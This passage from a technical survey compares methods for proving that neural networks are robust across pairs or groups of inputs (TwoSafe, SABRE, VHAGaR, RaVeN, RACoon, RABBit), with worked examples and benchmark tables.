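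With more than two labels, some predictions with confidence below τ also pass the margin test. Among five labels, a winner that leads each of the others by exactly ln(0.6/0.4) has a confidence of only 0.27. A close pair that passes the test with too little confidence will still satisfy the constraints after any number of splits, so the tool can run until its time limit even though the condition is true.

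### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called TwoSafe, which builds on VeryDiff and uses the commercial solver Gurobi for the linear programs. They tested it on four networks:

| Network | Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | predict bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| LHC | classify particles at CERN | 16 | 80 in two layers | 5 |
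| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 5 | 300 in six layers | 5 |
| HAR | recognise activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 6 |

Each run had a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. For Law, LHC and HAR, the region covered the whole normalised input space. For ACAS Xu, it was a much smaller box, with sides of 0.08, 1, 1, 0.05 and 0.05 for inputs scaled to [−1, 1], so "global" there means only within that box.

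| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.3 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 2.4 s | proved, 5.4 s |
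| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 | proved, 1.4 to 2.4 s | proved, 6 to 12 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
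| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7.2 s |

The proofs for HAR are the most impressive result because they cover 500 ReLU units and every pair of close inputs in a 561-dimensional box. An ε of 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range. Each proof took one pass of the differential analysis, with no splits.

The network's training probably helped, because its developers used L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The larger these values are, the more the difference bounds can grow from layer to layer. ACAS Xu has fewer units but six hidden layers, and the proofs of its symmetric condition took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits. The slowest proof finished less than five minutes before the time limit.

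The shift that a violation requires accounts for the pattern of successes and failures. For each network with mixed results, every setting that TwoSafe proved requires a larger shift than every setting that it left undecided:

| Network | ε | Largest shift left undecided | Smallest shift ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 1.69 (symmetric, τ = 0.7) | 2.20 (asymmetric, τ = 0.9) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.41 (asymmetric, τ = 0.6) | 0.81 (symmetric, τ = 0.6) |
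| HAR | 0.01 | 2.77 (symmetric, τ = 0.8) | 4.39 (symmetric, τ = 0.9) |

The symmetric condition therefore succeeds at lower thresholds mainly because it doubles the required shift. At τ = 0.9 it requires the same shift as the asymmetric condition at about τ = 0.988. Athavale and colleagues present the additional proofs as a practical benefit, which is true for a system that rejects every prediction below the threshold. For other systems, proving the asymmetric condition at a higher threshold may be just as easy and guarantees more about each confident prediction.

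Some results in the table also imply others. The asymmetric condition implies the symmetric one, so the 0.7-second proof of the asymmetric condition for LHC at τ = 0.9 also proves the symmetric condition, which TwoSafe took another 38 seconds to prove separately. The counterexample to the symmetric condition for HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6 consists of two close inputs with different labels, both with confidence above 0.6. It therefore also violates the asymmetric condition, although TwoSafe ran out of memory on that query.

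### The 2024 method on the same networks

Athavale and colleagues also ran the Marabou-based product-network method from 2024, which they extended to the symmetric condition. On Law it proved all four claims in about two seconds each, so the tools hardly differ on a network this small. On HAR it ran out of memory every time. On LHC it reported counterexamples for both conditions at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and timed out at 0.99. On ACAS Xu it timed out at every threshold for the asymmetric condition, while for the symmetric condition it reported counterexamples at 0.6 and 0.7 and timed out at 0.99.

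The published results list all ten of these counterexamples as spurious. For five of them, TwoSafe proved the condition that the counterexample was supposed to violate, and manual inspection confirmed that the alarms were false. The other five concern LHC settings on which TwoSafe timed out, so no proof contradicts them.

Athavale and colleagues blame the older method's approximation of softmax, which they say has an error of up to 0.40 for five labels. The 2024 error formula gives 0.343 for five labels with the published sigmoid error of δ = 0.005, and δ would need to be about 0.033 to reach 0.40. With six labels and the published δ, the formula gives 0.392. Athavale and colleagues also say the error grows linearly with the number of labels, but under the formula its growth slows as labels are added.

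The explanation holds with either figure. Eight of the ten false alarms occurred at thresholds of 0.8 or below, outside the range that the 2024 soundness theorem covers for five labels. At τ = 0.9, the query has to use a threshold of about 0.56. TwoSafe avoids this loss by testing margins. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the differential analysis and the better confidence test, without showing how much each contributes. Running Marabou with a margin test would separate the two effects.

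TwoSafe guards against vacuous proofs by running the classifier on the centres of its zonotopes and looking for a prediction above the confidence threshold. It found one for every network except ACAS Xu, whose proofs may therefore be vacuous. One such prediction is not enough for the symmetric condition, because if only one label ever exceeds the threshold, no two confident predictions can disagree and the condition holds for every ε.

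## What can be done when a two-execution proof is inconclusive?

A difference bound that is too loose to prove a claim doesn't refute it. Suppose the claim is that the two-unit network's score s changes by at most 0.25 between inputs within ε = 0.1 of each other. The claim is true because the largest possible change is 0.2, but difference bounds with linear expressions only prove that the change is at most 0.3.

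When the proof is inconclusive, the verifier's solver returns a candidate pair of inputs and values for everything it approximated. Here it could return x = (0.6, 0.6) and x′ = (0.5, 0.5), with the unstable unit's outputs 0.1 apart. The verifier discards the approximated values and runs the network on the two inputs. The scores are 1.2 and 1.0, which differ by only 0.2, so the candidate is a false alarm. This does not prove robustness, since another pair may still be a violation.

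Many candidates may satisfy the constraints, and some are more useful to test than others. When TwoSafe searches for a pair with labels j and k, it maximizes the second copy's score for k under these constraints. Athavale and colleagues do this to improve the odds of finding a real violation, but the tool has no separate search for counterexamples. After a false alarm, it has to split the problem into parts on which its approximations are tighter.

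### Pairs that straddle a cut

A verifier checking a single execution can split the input region in half and prove the claim on each half. With two copies of a network, proving the claim only for pairs in the same half is unsound, because it misses every pair with one input in each half.

In the part of the two-unit network's input space where x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0, 0.3], x₁ is always larger than x₂, so s = 2x₁ and the label changes at x₁ = 0.5. The inputs (0.45, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.2) have scores of 0.9 and 1.1, so they get different labels, each with confidence 0.525. They therefore violate the symmetric confidence condition for ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.52.

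Suppose the verifier restricts both copies to x₁ ≤ 0.5 in one check and to x₁ ≥ 0.5 in another. In the left half, no input has label A. In the right half, the only inputs with label B have x₁ = 0.5, and their confidence is 0.5, below the threshold. Each half satisfies the condition, so the verifier would report a proof of a false claim. Any cut along a boundary between labels can have this effect. A splitting rule that favours cuts after which the proof succeeds could even make such cuts more likely.

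One remedy is to halve the ranges of x and x′ separately and check all four combinations. Another is to split only the range of x and let x′ range over the same part enlarged by ε, as Katz and colleagues suggested for parallel solving in 2017. The second remedy needs fewer subproblems but gives x and x′ different ranges.

### Splitting the variables of a halo zonotope

Athavale and colleagues split the variables of the zonotope instead of the input coordinates. In a halo zonotope, the variable e₁ selects a point common to both inputs, while e₂ and e₃ move the inputs away from it separately. For a coordinate in [0, 1] with ε = 0.1, splitting e₁ gives

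```
lower half:  x  = 0.275 + 0.225·e₁ + 0.05·e₂
             x′ = 0.275 + 0.225·e₁ + 0.05·e₃
upper half:  x  = 0.725 + 0.225·e₁ + 0.05·e₂
             x′ = 0.725 + 0.225·e₁ + 0.05·e₃
```

The split halves the coefficient of e₁ and moves the centre down or up by the same amount. The expression for the difference, 0.05·e₂ − 0.05·e₃, does not contain e₁, so the split does not change it.

Every pair in the original zonotope corresponds to some value of e₁ that lies in at least one of the halves, so no pair is lost. Athavale and colleagues also checked this argument in Isabelle. For the pair 0.45 and 0.55, the common point is 0.5, which belongs to both halves.

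The two halves overlap. Both inputs range over [0, 0.55] in the lower half and over [0.45, 1] in the upper half, so the verifier covers a strip of width ε twice. Athavale and colleagues say the overlap is small and shrinks as the number of splits grows. The coefficients show that it stays at ε if the tool splits only e₁, and shrinks when the tool also splits e₂ or e₃.

Splitting e₂ and e₃ can also establish which input is larger in a coordinate. If e₂ is at least 0 and e₃ is at most 0, then x − x′ lies in [0, 0.1].

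To choose a variable, TwoSafe estimates how strongly each one influences the outputs. A direct comparison would nearly always favour the common-point variables because their coefficients are much larger. For an input range of [−1, 1] and ε = 0.001, their coefficient is 0.9995, compared with 0.0005 for the other kind. TwoSafe therefore divides each variable's influence by the average scale for its kind, then picks the variable with the largest result.

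The number of pieces can grow quickly. For ACAS Xu with ε = 0.001, proving the symmetric condition took 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. The lower threshold required 59 times as many splits and 47 times as much time. Even the harder proof divided the region only coarsely. The network's five inputs give 15 variables, and halving each variable once would produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 pieces. If evenly distributed, 168,798 splits amount to about 17 successive halvings, or little more than one per variable. Halving every variable would be impossible for HAR, which has 1,683 of them, but its proofs needed no splits.

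### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Fukuda and colleagues split the problem inside the network rather than dividing the input region. Their tool, SABRE, starts from the difference bounds that RaVeN computes. It then selects a ReLU unit and splits on the sign of d, the difference between the unit's inputs in the two executions. One subproblem assumes d ≥ 0 and the other d ≤ 0, so together they cover every pair of inputs.

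While d can have either sign, the verifier has to bound D, the difference between the unit's outputs, with two slanted lines. Once the sign is fixed, the limits are straight:

```
d ≥ 0:   0 ≤ D ≤ d
d ≤ 0:   d ≤ D ≤ 0
```

If d ranges over [−u, u], the slanted lines enclose an area of 2u² in the plane of d and D. The split leaves two triangles with a total area of u², so it removes half the area.

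In the two-unit network, one such split makes the bound exact. The unit that computes x₁ + x₂ contributes Δx₁ + Δx₂ to the difference in score, and the other unit has d = Δx₁ − Δx₂. If d ≥ 0, then s − s′ is at most Δx₁ + Δx₂ + d = 2Δx₁, which is at most 0.2. If d ≤ 0, the second unit contributes at most 0, so s − s′ is at most Δx₁ + Δx₂, which is also at most 0.2. By symmetry, the lower limit is −0.2. This proves the claim with the limit of 0.25.

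An ordinary split instead fixes whether the unit is zero or positive in one execution. Splitting the first copy's unit lowers the upper limit to 0.2 but leaves the lower limit at −0.3, because the second copy's unit is still approximated. The verifier must also split the second copy's unit, which produces four subproblems instead of two.

Fukuda and colleagues report a similar contrast on a small network. Splitting a neuron in one execution bounds the output difference by [−0.15, 0.15], while splitting on the difference between the paired neurons gives [−0.067, 0.15]. Only the lower bound improves, so the benefit is harder to judge. If both inputs range over the same region, swapping them reverses the sign of the output difference, so a bound on one side that holds for all pairs also holds on the other with its sign reversed. If the second interval covers every pair, it would then prove a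 limit of 0.067 in both directions. If it covers only one of the two subproblems, the worst-case bound is still 0.15, but less remains to be ruled out in that subproblem.

### Choosing which difference to split

A network has one difference to split for each ReLU unit, and trying them all would require solving two new problems for each. SABRE instead estimates the benefit of each split using the dual of the linear program that bounds the output difference.

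A dual problem assigns a multiplier to each constraint of the original optimization problem. Any permitted multipliers give a valid bound, though not necessarily the tightest one. Fukuda and colleagues compute one set of multipliers in a single pass from the output back to the inputs. The resulting bound is a sum in which each neuron has its own terms, including the error introduced by approximating its ReLU in either copy and by approximating the difference between the copies.

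For each candidate neuron, SABRE recalculates only that neuron's terms as they would be after the split, then chooses the neuron with the largest estimated improvement. The recalculation takes constant time per candidate because the required values are already available. In the two-unit network, the slanted line for the second unit gives D ≤ 0.5·d + 0.1, and the unit has weight 1 in the score. The constant 0.1 is the error from approximating the difference, and it equals the gap between the proven limit of 0.3 and the real maximum of 0.2.

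The method adapts BaBSR, a ranking rule from ordinary branch and bound. The ranking affects only the speed of the search, so a poor ranking cannot make a proof unsound.

### Why SABRE is incomplete

Ordinary branch and bound eventually fixes every unit as zero or positive, which leaves nothing to approximate. SABRE fixes only the signs of differences, so even after it has fixed all of them, D can be anything between 0 and d, and the units in each copy may still be unstable.

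A network with one input x in [−1, 1] shows the problem. Let its output be

```
f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
```

which always equals x. For ε = 0.1, the output therefore changes by at most 0.1. Suppose x − x′ = d ≥ 0. The first unit's output then rises by something between 0 and d, and the second unit's output falls by something between 0 and d. In the real network, the two changes always add up to exactly d, but the constraints allow both to equal d at once. The proven limit is 0.2, and no further sign split can lower it. Splitting the individual units in both copies would give the exact answer.

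Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because a reasonably hard problem usually has more differences to split than the time limit allows. They think the two kinds of split could be combined, but this would need a rule for when to switch between them, which they leave to future work.

### SABRE on 817 problems

The experiments test whether one chosen output changes by at most δ between close inputs. Besides ACAS Xu, they use networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with three variants. One splits on the signs of randomly chosen differences. The other two split individual units, one ranking them with the ordinary BaBSR rule and the other with the new dual formula. The BaBSR variant resembles RABBit, an earlier branch-and-bound tool for a different relational property.

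Every method runs RaVeN first, so the last four columns count only additional problems solved:

| Data set | Problems | RaVeN alone | SABRE | Random signs | Single units, BaBSR | Single units, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | +67 | +44 | +12 | +9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | +54 | +44 | +23 | +27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | +27 | +11 | +6 | +8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | +23 | +8 | +28 | +31 |
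| GTSRB | 117 | 9 | +33 | +9 | +24 | +23 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | +204 | +116 | +93 | +98 |

SABRE raises the number of solved problems from 115 to 319, or 39% of the total. The remaining 498 reached the time limit, which was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST and between 30 minutes and two hours for the others.

On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, what is split matters more than how the splits are ranked, since random sign splits solve more problems than ranked splits of individual units. Random sign splits do badly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where SABRE's advantage over them comes entirely from its ranking.

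CIFAR-10 is the only data set on which splitting individual units works better overall, and the result depends on ε. At ε = 1/256, both ways of ranking individual units solve 16 additional problems each, and SABRE solves 5. At ε = 3/256, the individual methods solve 4 each and SABRE solves 8. Fukuda and colleagues point out that the differences have narrow ranges when ε is small, so fixing a sign removes little. They also found many more unstable units in this network than in the other image networks, and sign splits do little to reduce the errors that such units cause within each copy.

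Another test on 45 problems varied how many input coordinates could change. With an eighth of the coordinates free to change, SABRE solved 41 problems and the two individual-split methods solved 39 and 40. With all of them free, SABRE solved 24 and the other two solved 15 and 17. SABRE's lead grew as the average number of unstable units rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068 over the two copies, so having many unstable units does not by itself favour individual splits.

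In these experiments, "global" robustness for the three image data sets covers only a box around one seed image. Both inputs come from this box, in which no pixel value differs from the seed's by more than 12/256. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the larger operating regions of the original benchmark. The results therefore show that sign splits tighten relational proofs, but not that SABRE can verify an image classifier over its whole input space.

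SABRE makes few splits, but each takes a long time because it solves linear programs over both copies for each subproblem. On ACAS Xu, it examined an average of 116 subproblems in about 86 seconds, or roughly 0.7 seconds each. TwoSafe handled about 24 splits per second in its longest ACAS Xu proof. The properties, regions and machines were different, so these rates do not show which tool is faster on the same problem.

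### Solving both copies exactly

A verifier can also avoid approximation altogether by encoding the two copies as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. VHAGaR, the tool that *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* introduces, gives every ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, its output y satisfies

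```
y ≥ 0      y ≥ z      y ≤ u·a      y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
```

When a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and when a = 0, they force y = 0. The encoding is exact, so an optimal solution is never a false alarm, apart from rounding errors. However, the second copy doubles the number of 0-1 variables, which doubles the exponent in the worst-case solving time.

VHAGaR computes the smallest margin above which a chosen class is safe from a given perturbation, rather than testing a given confidence. It does this by looking for the largest margin at which a violation still exists. In the two-unit network with ε = 0.1, this margin is 0.2 for label A. The input (0.6, 0.6) has that margin, and a perturbation can move it to (0.5, 0.5), which has label B. No input labeled A with a larger margin can lose its label.

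This formulation makes even an unfinished search useful. The solver maintains a lower limit from the violations it has found and an upper limit from the possibilities it has excluded. If it runs out of time with limits of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, it has found a violation at a margin of 0.1 and proven every input with a margin above 0.5 safe, leaving only the range in between undecided.

### How dependencies prune the search

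When two copies of a network run on related inputs, the values of their neurons are often related too, and VHAGaR adds these relations as constraints. If a neuron has the same value in both copies, its two 0-1 variables are equal and one of them can be removed. If the neuron's value in the first copy is never below its value in the second, the solver can exclude the combination in which the neuron is zero in the first copy and positive in the second.

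An example in the paper has 16 input pixels, a convolutional layer of four neurons and a layer of two. The perturbation blackens one corner pixel. Three of the four convolutional neurons do not receive that pixel, so their values are the same in both copies. The fourth can only decrease. In the next layer, because of the signs of the weights, one neuron can only decrease and the other can only increase. Without these relations, the 12 neurons across both copies have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of states. With them, the three equal pairs have two combinations each and the three ordered pairs have three each, which leaves 2³ × 3³ = 216.

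VHAGaR derives many of these relations by following the signs of weights and differences from layer to layer. It also compares the neurons' ranges in the two copies. If neither method determines a relation, it solves small optimisation problems to find the largest and smallest difference between corresponding neurons. Comparing every pair of neurons would take too long, so the tool compares only neurons in the same position, or in shifted positions when the perturbation moves the image.

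SABRE handles each sign of a difference as a separate case, while VHAGaR can use a sign only if it holds for all pairs of inputs. This requirement limits VHAGaR's pruning when any coordinate may move up or down by ε, because both inputs then range over the same box and swapping them reverses every difference. A neuron's values in the two copies can therefore have a fixed order only if they are always equal. VHAGaR's ordering constraints are much more useful for perturbations with a direction, such as blackening part of an image.

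A second technique helps with all perturbations. Before the exact search starts, VHAGaR takes inputs with widely different margins and uses gradient steps to change the inputs and their perturbations together, looking for inputs with large margins that still lose their label. The largest margin found gives the solver a lower limit, so it can skip every branch that could only contain smaller margins. If a unit is zero for most of the inputs found, or positive for most of them, the solver also receives that state as a hint. A wrong hint may slow the search but cannot make the result incorrect.

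On a convolutional MNIST network with 540 neurons and a blackened patch, VHAGaR's two limits met after 72 seconds, while those from the plain encoding were still far apart after ten minutes. Over several fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, VHAGaR's average gap after at most three hours was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times faster than the plain encoding. That speedup reflects both the dependencies and the gradient search, and the tests included perturbations with a direction, so it may overstate the gain for coordinate-wise changes. The gaps are in units of the networks' scores, so a gap of 1.9 is small only for a network whose margins are usually much larger.

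## What changes when several inputs share one perturbation?

A local robustness proof allows for a different perturbation of every input, but many real disturbances affect all inputs alike. A faulty camera distorts every image in the same way, and an attacker who puts a sticker on the lens must use that one sticker for all the images that follow. A single perturbation that causes errors on many inputs is called a universal adversarial perturbation. Banerjee and Singh consider attacks that use one perturbation for all inputs more practical than attacks tailored to individual inputs.

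### Counting errors under one perturbation

Take k fixed inputs x₁, …, xₖ with known correct labels and add the same perturbation p to all of them. The quantity to verify is the accuracy under the worst permitted p:

```
worst-case accuracy = (1/k) · min over ‖p‖ ≤ ε of
                      (number of inputs xᵢ for which label(xᵢ + p) is correct)
```

For k = 1, this is ordinary local robustness. For larger k, each run still starts in the ball around its own xᵢ, and its correct label is still a constant, but a single run may no longer be enough to refute a claim. Suppose the claim is that no permitted perturbation p makes the classifier mislabel both x₁ + p and x₂ + p. A run in which it mislabels x₁ + p doesn't refute this, because it may still label x₂ + p correctly. Refuting the claim takes a second run, with the same p, in which x₂ + p is also mislabeled. In general, refuting the claim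 that at least m of the k inputs stay correct takes k − m + 1 runs.

Unlike in global robustness, the correct labels are known in advance, and the runs belong together only because they share p.

The product network for this problem has k copies of the classifier but only one input, p. If the first layer has weights W and biases c, copy i computes

```
W·(xᵢ + p) + c  =  W·p + (W·xᵢ + c)
```

As functions of the shared perturbation p, the copies have the same weights and differ only in their first-layer biases. The permitted perturbations form a box with as many dimensions as a single input, however large k is. A verifier proves that no perturbation breaks all k inputs by showing that no p in this box makes every copy misclassify its input.

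### Two inputs that cannot fail together

Let a classifier with one input x give label P if x is above 0 and label N otherwise. The inputs 0.05 and −0.05 then have opposite labels, both correct, and ε is 0.1. With x itself as the score for P and 0 as the score for N, the margins of the correct labels are

```
input 0.05:    margin = 0.05 + p
input −0.05:   margin = 0.05 − p
```

Each margin can fall to −0.05, so neither input is locally robust, and separate local proofs guarantee an accuracy of 0. A perturbation below −0.05 breaks the first input, and one above 0.05 breaks the second. No perturbation breaks both, because the margins always add up to 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.05 or more. A joint proof therefore guarantees an accuracy of one half. This is the best possible guarantee, since p = 0.1 breaks the second input.

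Both local claims are false, so more precise local proofs would not help. The joint proof succeeds by using the fact that the two inputs need perturbations in opposite directions.

With more inputs, there is a choice of which ones to relate. To prove that at least 45 of 50 inputs stay correct, a verifier must show that no perturbation breaks six of them at once, and there are 15,890,700 groups of six. Proofs about smaller groups give stronger guarantees. Showing that no perturbation breaks any two of six inputs means that at most one of the six can fail, whereas showing only that no perturbation breaks all six means that up to five may fail. Claims about larger groups are easier to prove, though, because a perturbation has to break more inputs to refute them.

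### Differences between executions: RaVeN

RaVeN (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) applies difference bounds to this problem. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) describes RaVeN as an abstract interpretation that tracks linear relations between several executions at every layer.

The initial difference between two inputs is a known constant, since (xᵢ + p) − (xⱼ + p) = xᵢ − xⱼ, whereas a global robustness proof starts from a range of differences. In the example, the constant is 0.1. If a perturbation pushes the first score down to 0 or below, the second score is at most −0.1, so the second input keeps its label N.

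The weighted sums in the first hidden layer also differ by a constant, W·(xᵢ − xⱼ). Its sign is known, so the difference between the ReLU outputs can be bounded between 0 and this constant without slanted lines. This difference is uncertain only when a ReLU unit is unstable in one of the executions, or is active in one and inactive in the other. But the constant can be large, and a smaller ε does not shrink it because it depends on how much the two images differ. In global robustness, the initial differences are never larger than ε.

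The number of relations is another difficulty, because five inputs form 10 pairs and 50 inputs form 1,225. Suresh and colleagues report that the constraints RaVeN adds at every layer limit how many executions it can handle, so they tested it with k = 5. The next table gives the accuracy that RaVeN guaranteed and the results of two later tools, RACoon and RABBit. All five networks are convolutional, with about 80,000 parameters. DiffAI, SABR and CITRUS are training methods that make robustness easier to prove. CITRUS comes from *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024).

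| Network | ε | RaVeN | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.13 | 66% | 63% | 82% |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 51% | 50% | 66% |
| MNIST, CITRUS | 0.14 | 82% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, SABR | 4/255 | 48% | 48% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 79% | 78% | 82% |

In Suresh and colleagues' results, RACoon is up to three percentage points less precise than RaVeN, though they say it maintains RaVeN's precision while scaling better.

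### Bounds optimised together: RACoon

For each input, Banerjee and Singh's RACoon computes a linear lower bound on the margin, aᵢ + Lᵢ·p, where p is the shared perturbation, aᵢ is the bound when p = 0, and Lᵢ is the vector of slopes. It then takes a weighted average of these bounds, with nonnegative weights wᵢ that sum to 1, rather than comparing the executions neuron by neuron. If the average is nonnegative for every allowed p, then for every such p at least one margin is nonnegative, so no single perturbation causes all the inputs to be misclassified.

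The worst perturbation moves each coordinate by ε against the combined slope, which gives the average a minimum of

```
sum over i of wᵢ·aᵢ  −  ε · sum over coordinates j of | sum over i of wᵢ·Lᵢⱼ |
```

Slopes with opposite signs cancel inside the absolute value. In the example, both inputs have a = 0.05, and their slopes are 1 and −1. Equal weights cancel the slopes and give a bound of 0.05. Putting all the weight on one input is equivalent to a separate local proof and gives a bound of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05.

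For fixed linear bounds, this method can prove any claim that the bounds are strong enough to prove, because linear programming duality guarantees that suitable weights exist. That leaves the choice of bounds. α-CROWN chooses its lower slopes α to maximize one input's worst margin, which can be the wrong goal when inputs share a perturbation.

To see why, let the score for P be ReLU(x + 0.03) − 0.03. It is positive exactly when x is above 0, so the labels are the same as before. The lower bound for the first input now depends on α, while the second input uses the fixed upper line of the ReLU:

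```
input 0.05:    margin ≥ α·(0.08 + p) − 0.03
input −0.05:   margin ≥ −0.01 − 0.4·p
```

For the first input alone, α = 0 is best because it gives a constant bound of −0.03, the exact minimum, while α = 1 lets the bound fall to −0.05. But the joint proof fails with α = 0, because both bounds are negative at p = 0. With α = 1, the first bound becomes 0.05 + p, which is negative only for p below −0.05. The second is negative only for p above −0.025, so the two are never negative together. Weighting the first bound by 2/7 and the second by 5/7 cancels their slopes and proves a lower bound of about 0.007 on the weighted sum.

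RACoon therefore adjusts the slopes and the weights together by gradient ascent, and every permitted choice gives a valid bound. Banerjee and Singh tested joint tuning on pairs of images with four networks. In all four cases, joint tuning proved that no perturbation causes both images to be misclassified. Separately tuned bounds could not prove this, even after a linear program combined them.

### How RACoon chooses groups

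RACoon first tries to prove each input robust on its own. It sets aside the inputs it proves robust, which loses no precision because no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify them. It then ranks the rest by their worst-case margins and picks the six that came closest to a proof. It runs 20 steps of joint tuning on each of the 56 possible groups of one to four of these inputs.

With more than two labels, each input has several competing labels, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the group. RACoon tunes the slopes only for the combination that looks most likely to fail and reuses them for the other labels.

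A mixed-integer program then combines all the linear bounds to find the single perturbation p that could cause the most inputs to be misclassified. Its 0-1 variables record whether each margin can be negative. RACoon needs at most one such variable for each label of each input, plus one for each input, instead of one for every ReLU unit in every copy of the network.

The number of inputs related matters more than the size of the groups. On an MNIST network with ordinary training and ε = 0.1, RACoon guaranteed 26.5% accuracy when it tuned a single pair and 34.5% when it tuned all pairs among seven inputs. Allowing groups of up to four among the same seven inputs left the result at 34.5% but increased the running time from 5.1 to 8.2 seconds. On the four networks that Banerjee and Singh tested this way, using groups larger than pairs never raised the guaranteed accuracy by more than one percentage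 point.

### How much joint tuning adds

The main experiments use 14 convolutional networks with 60,000 to 2.5 million parameters. Each result is an average over ten random samples, with k = 20 for MNIST and k = 10 for CIFAR-10. The baseline is a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues that links only the inputs and uses fixed linear bounds for each execution. The table below lists half of the networks. IBP and COLT are methods for training provably robust networks, and IBP is based on interval bounds.

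| Network | ε | Separate local proofs | Fixed bounds, shared p | Bounds tuned separately, shared p | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48% | 50.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, COLT | 0.15 | 69% | 69% | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, IBP, 400,000 parameters | 0.20 | 80.5% | 82% | 91% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1/255 | 52% | 55% | 55% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, IBP, 60,000 parameters | 6/255 | 17% | 17% | 29% | 39% |
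| CIFAR-10, IBP, 2.2 million parameters | 3/255 | 46% | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI, 2.5 million parameters | 3/255 | 17% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Banerjee and Singh highlight a gain of up to 22 points over the fixed bounds, which occurs on the small CIFAR-10 network with IBP training. More than half of that gain comes from tuning the slopes at all, which α-CROWN already did for single executions. Over all 14 networks, RACoon guarantees 10.1 points more on average than the method with fixed bounds and 4.7 points more than separately tuned bounds with a shared perturbation, so tuning the executions together accounts for less than half of the average gain.

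The same method can prove a maximum number of digits that a classifier misreads when one perturbation affects a whole string of binary digits. For strings of 20 digits and ε = 0.3 on one MNIST network, the proven maximum averaged 12 errors with separate local proofs, 11 with fixed bounds and a shared perturbation, and 3 with RACoon.

The computation needed for the initial local proofs grows in proportion to k. Joint tuning takes the same amount of computation for any k as long as the number of selected inputs stays at six, but the final mixed-integer program can grow exponentially. RACoon remained fast in practice, with its average time on an MNIST network with 1.8 million parameters rising from 7.6 seconds at k = 20 to 14.3 seconds at k = 50. Removing the proved inputs first reduces the time considerably. On the small MNIST network with ordinary training, RACoon took 4.2 seconds at k = 50,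 while the fixed-bound method, which keeps every input, took 31.8 seconds.

### Branching over several executions: RABBit

RACoon computes its bounds once and cannot refine them when they are too loose. Suresh and colleagues added branch and bound in RABBit, which combines two searches.

The first, called strong bounding, works on a product network with one copy for each input in a group. It splits ReLU units in any copy into zero and positive cases, and tunes the slopes, weights and split multipliers together. If the joint bound is nonnegative in every subproblem, no single perturbation causes all the inputs in the group to be misclassified.

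This search becomes computationally demanding because the numbers of cases for the different copies multiply. With two copies, 10,000 subproblems cover about 100 cases per copy. Two separate searches could examine 5,000 cases each with the same total number of subproblems.

The second search, strong branching, therefore splits each execution separately. Each subproblem would normally produce its own linear bound, and thousands of bounds would make the final mixed-integer program too hard to solve. RABBit avoids this by keeping the slopes that RACoon found through joint tuning and using branch and bound only to raise the constant term, as far as the search can prove for the entire ball. Each execution then has only a few linear bounds, with slopes that still suit the joint proof.

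RABBit runs RACoon first and uses its results to decide where to search. It considers up to 10 unproved inputs for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST, again starting with those closest to a proof. It applies strong bounding first to the groups for which RACoon's joint bound was highest. The final program includes the improved linear bounds and, for every group S that strong bounding has proved, the constraint

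```
sum of zᵢ over i in S  ≥  1
```

where zᵢ is 1 if input i stays correct. The program minimises the number of correct inputs under these constraints.

For the main experiments, Suresh and colleagues used k = 50, ten random samples per network and a limit of 50 minutes per sample. They compared RABBit with RACoon and with several verifiers that treat each execution separately:

| Network | ε | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | Best separate verifier | RABBit |
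|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1/255 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
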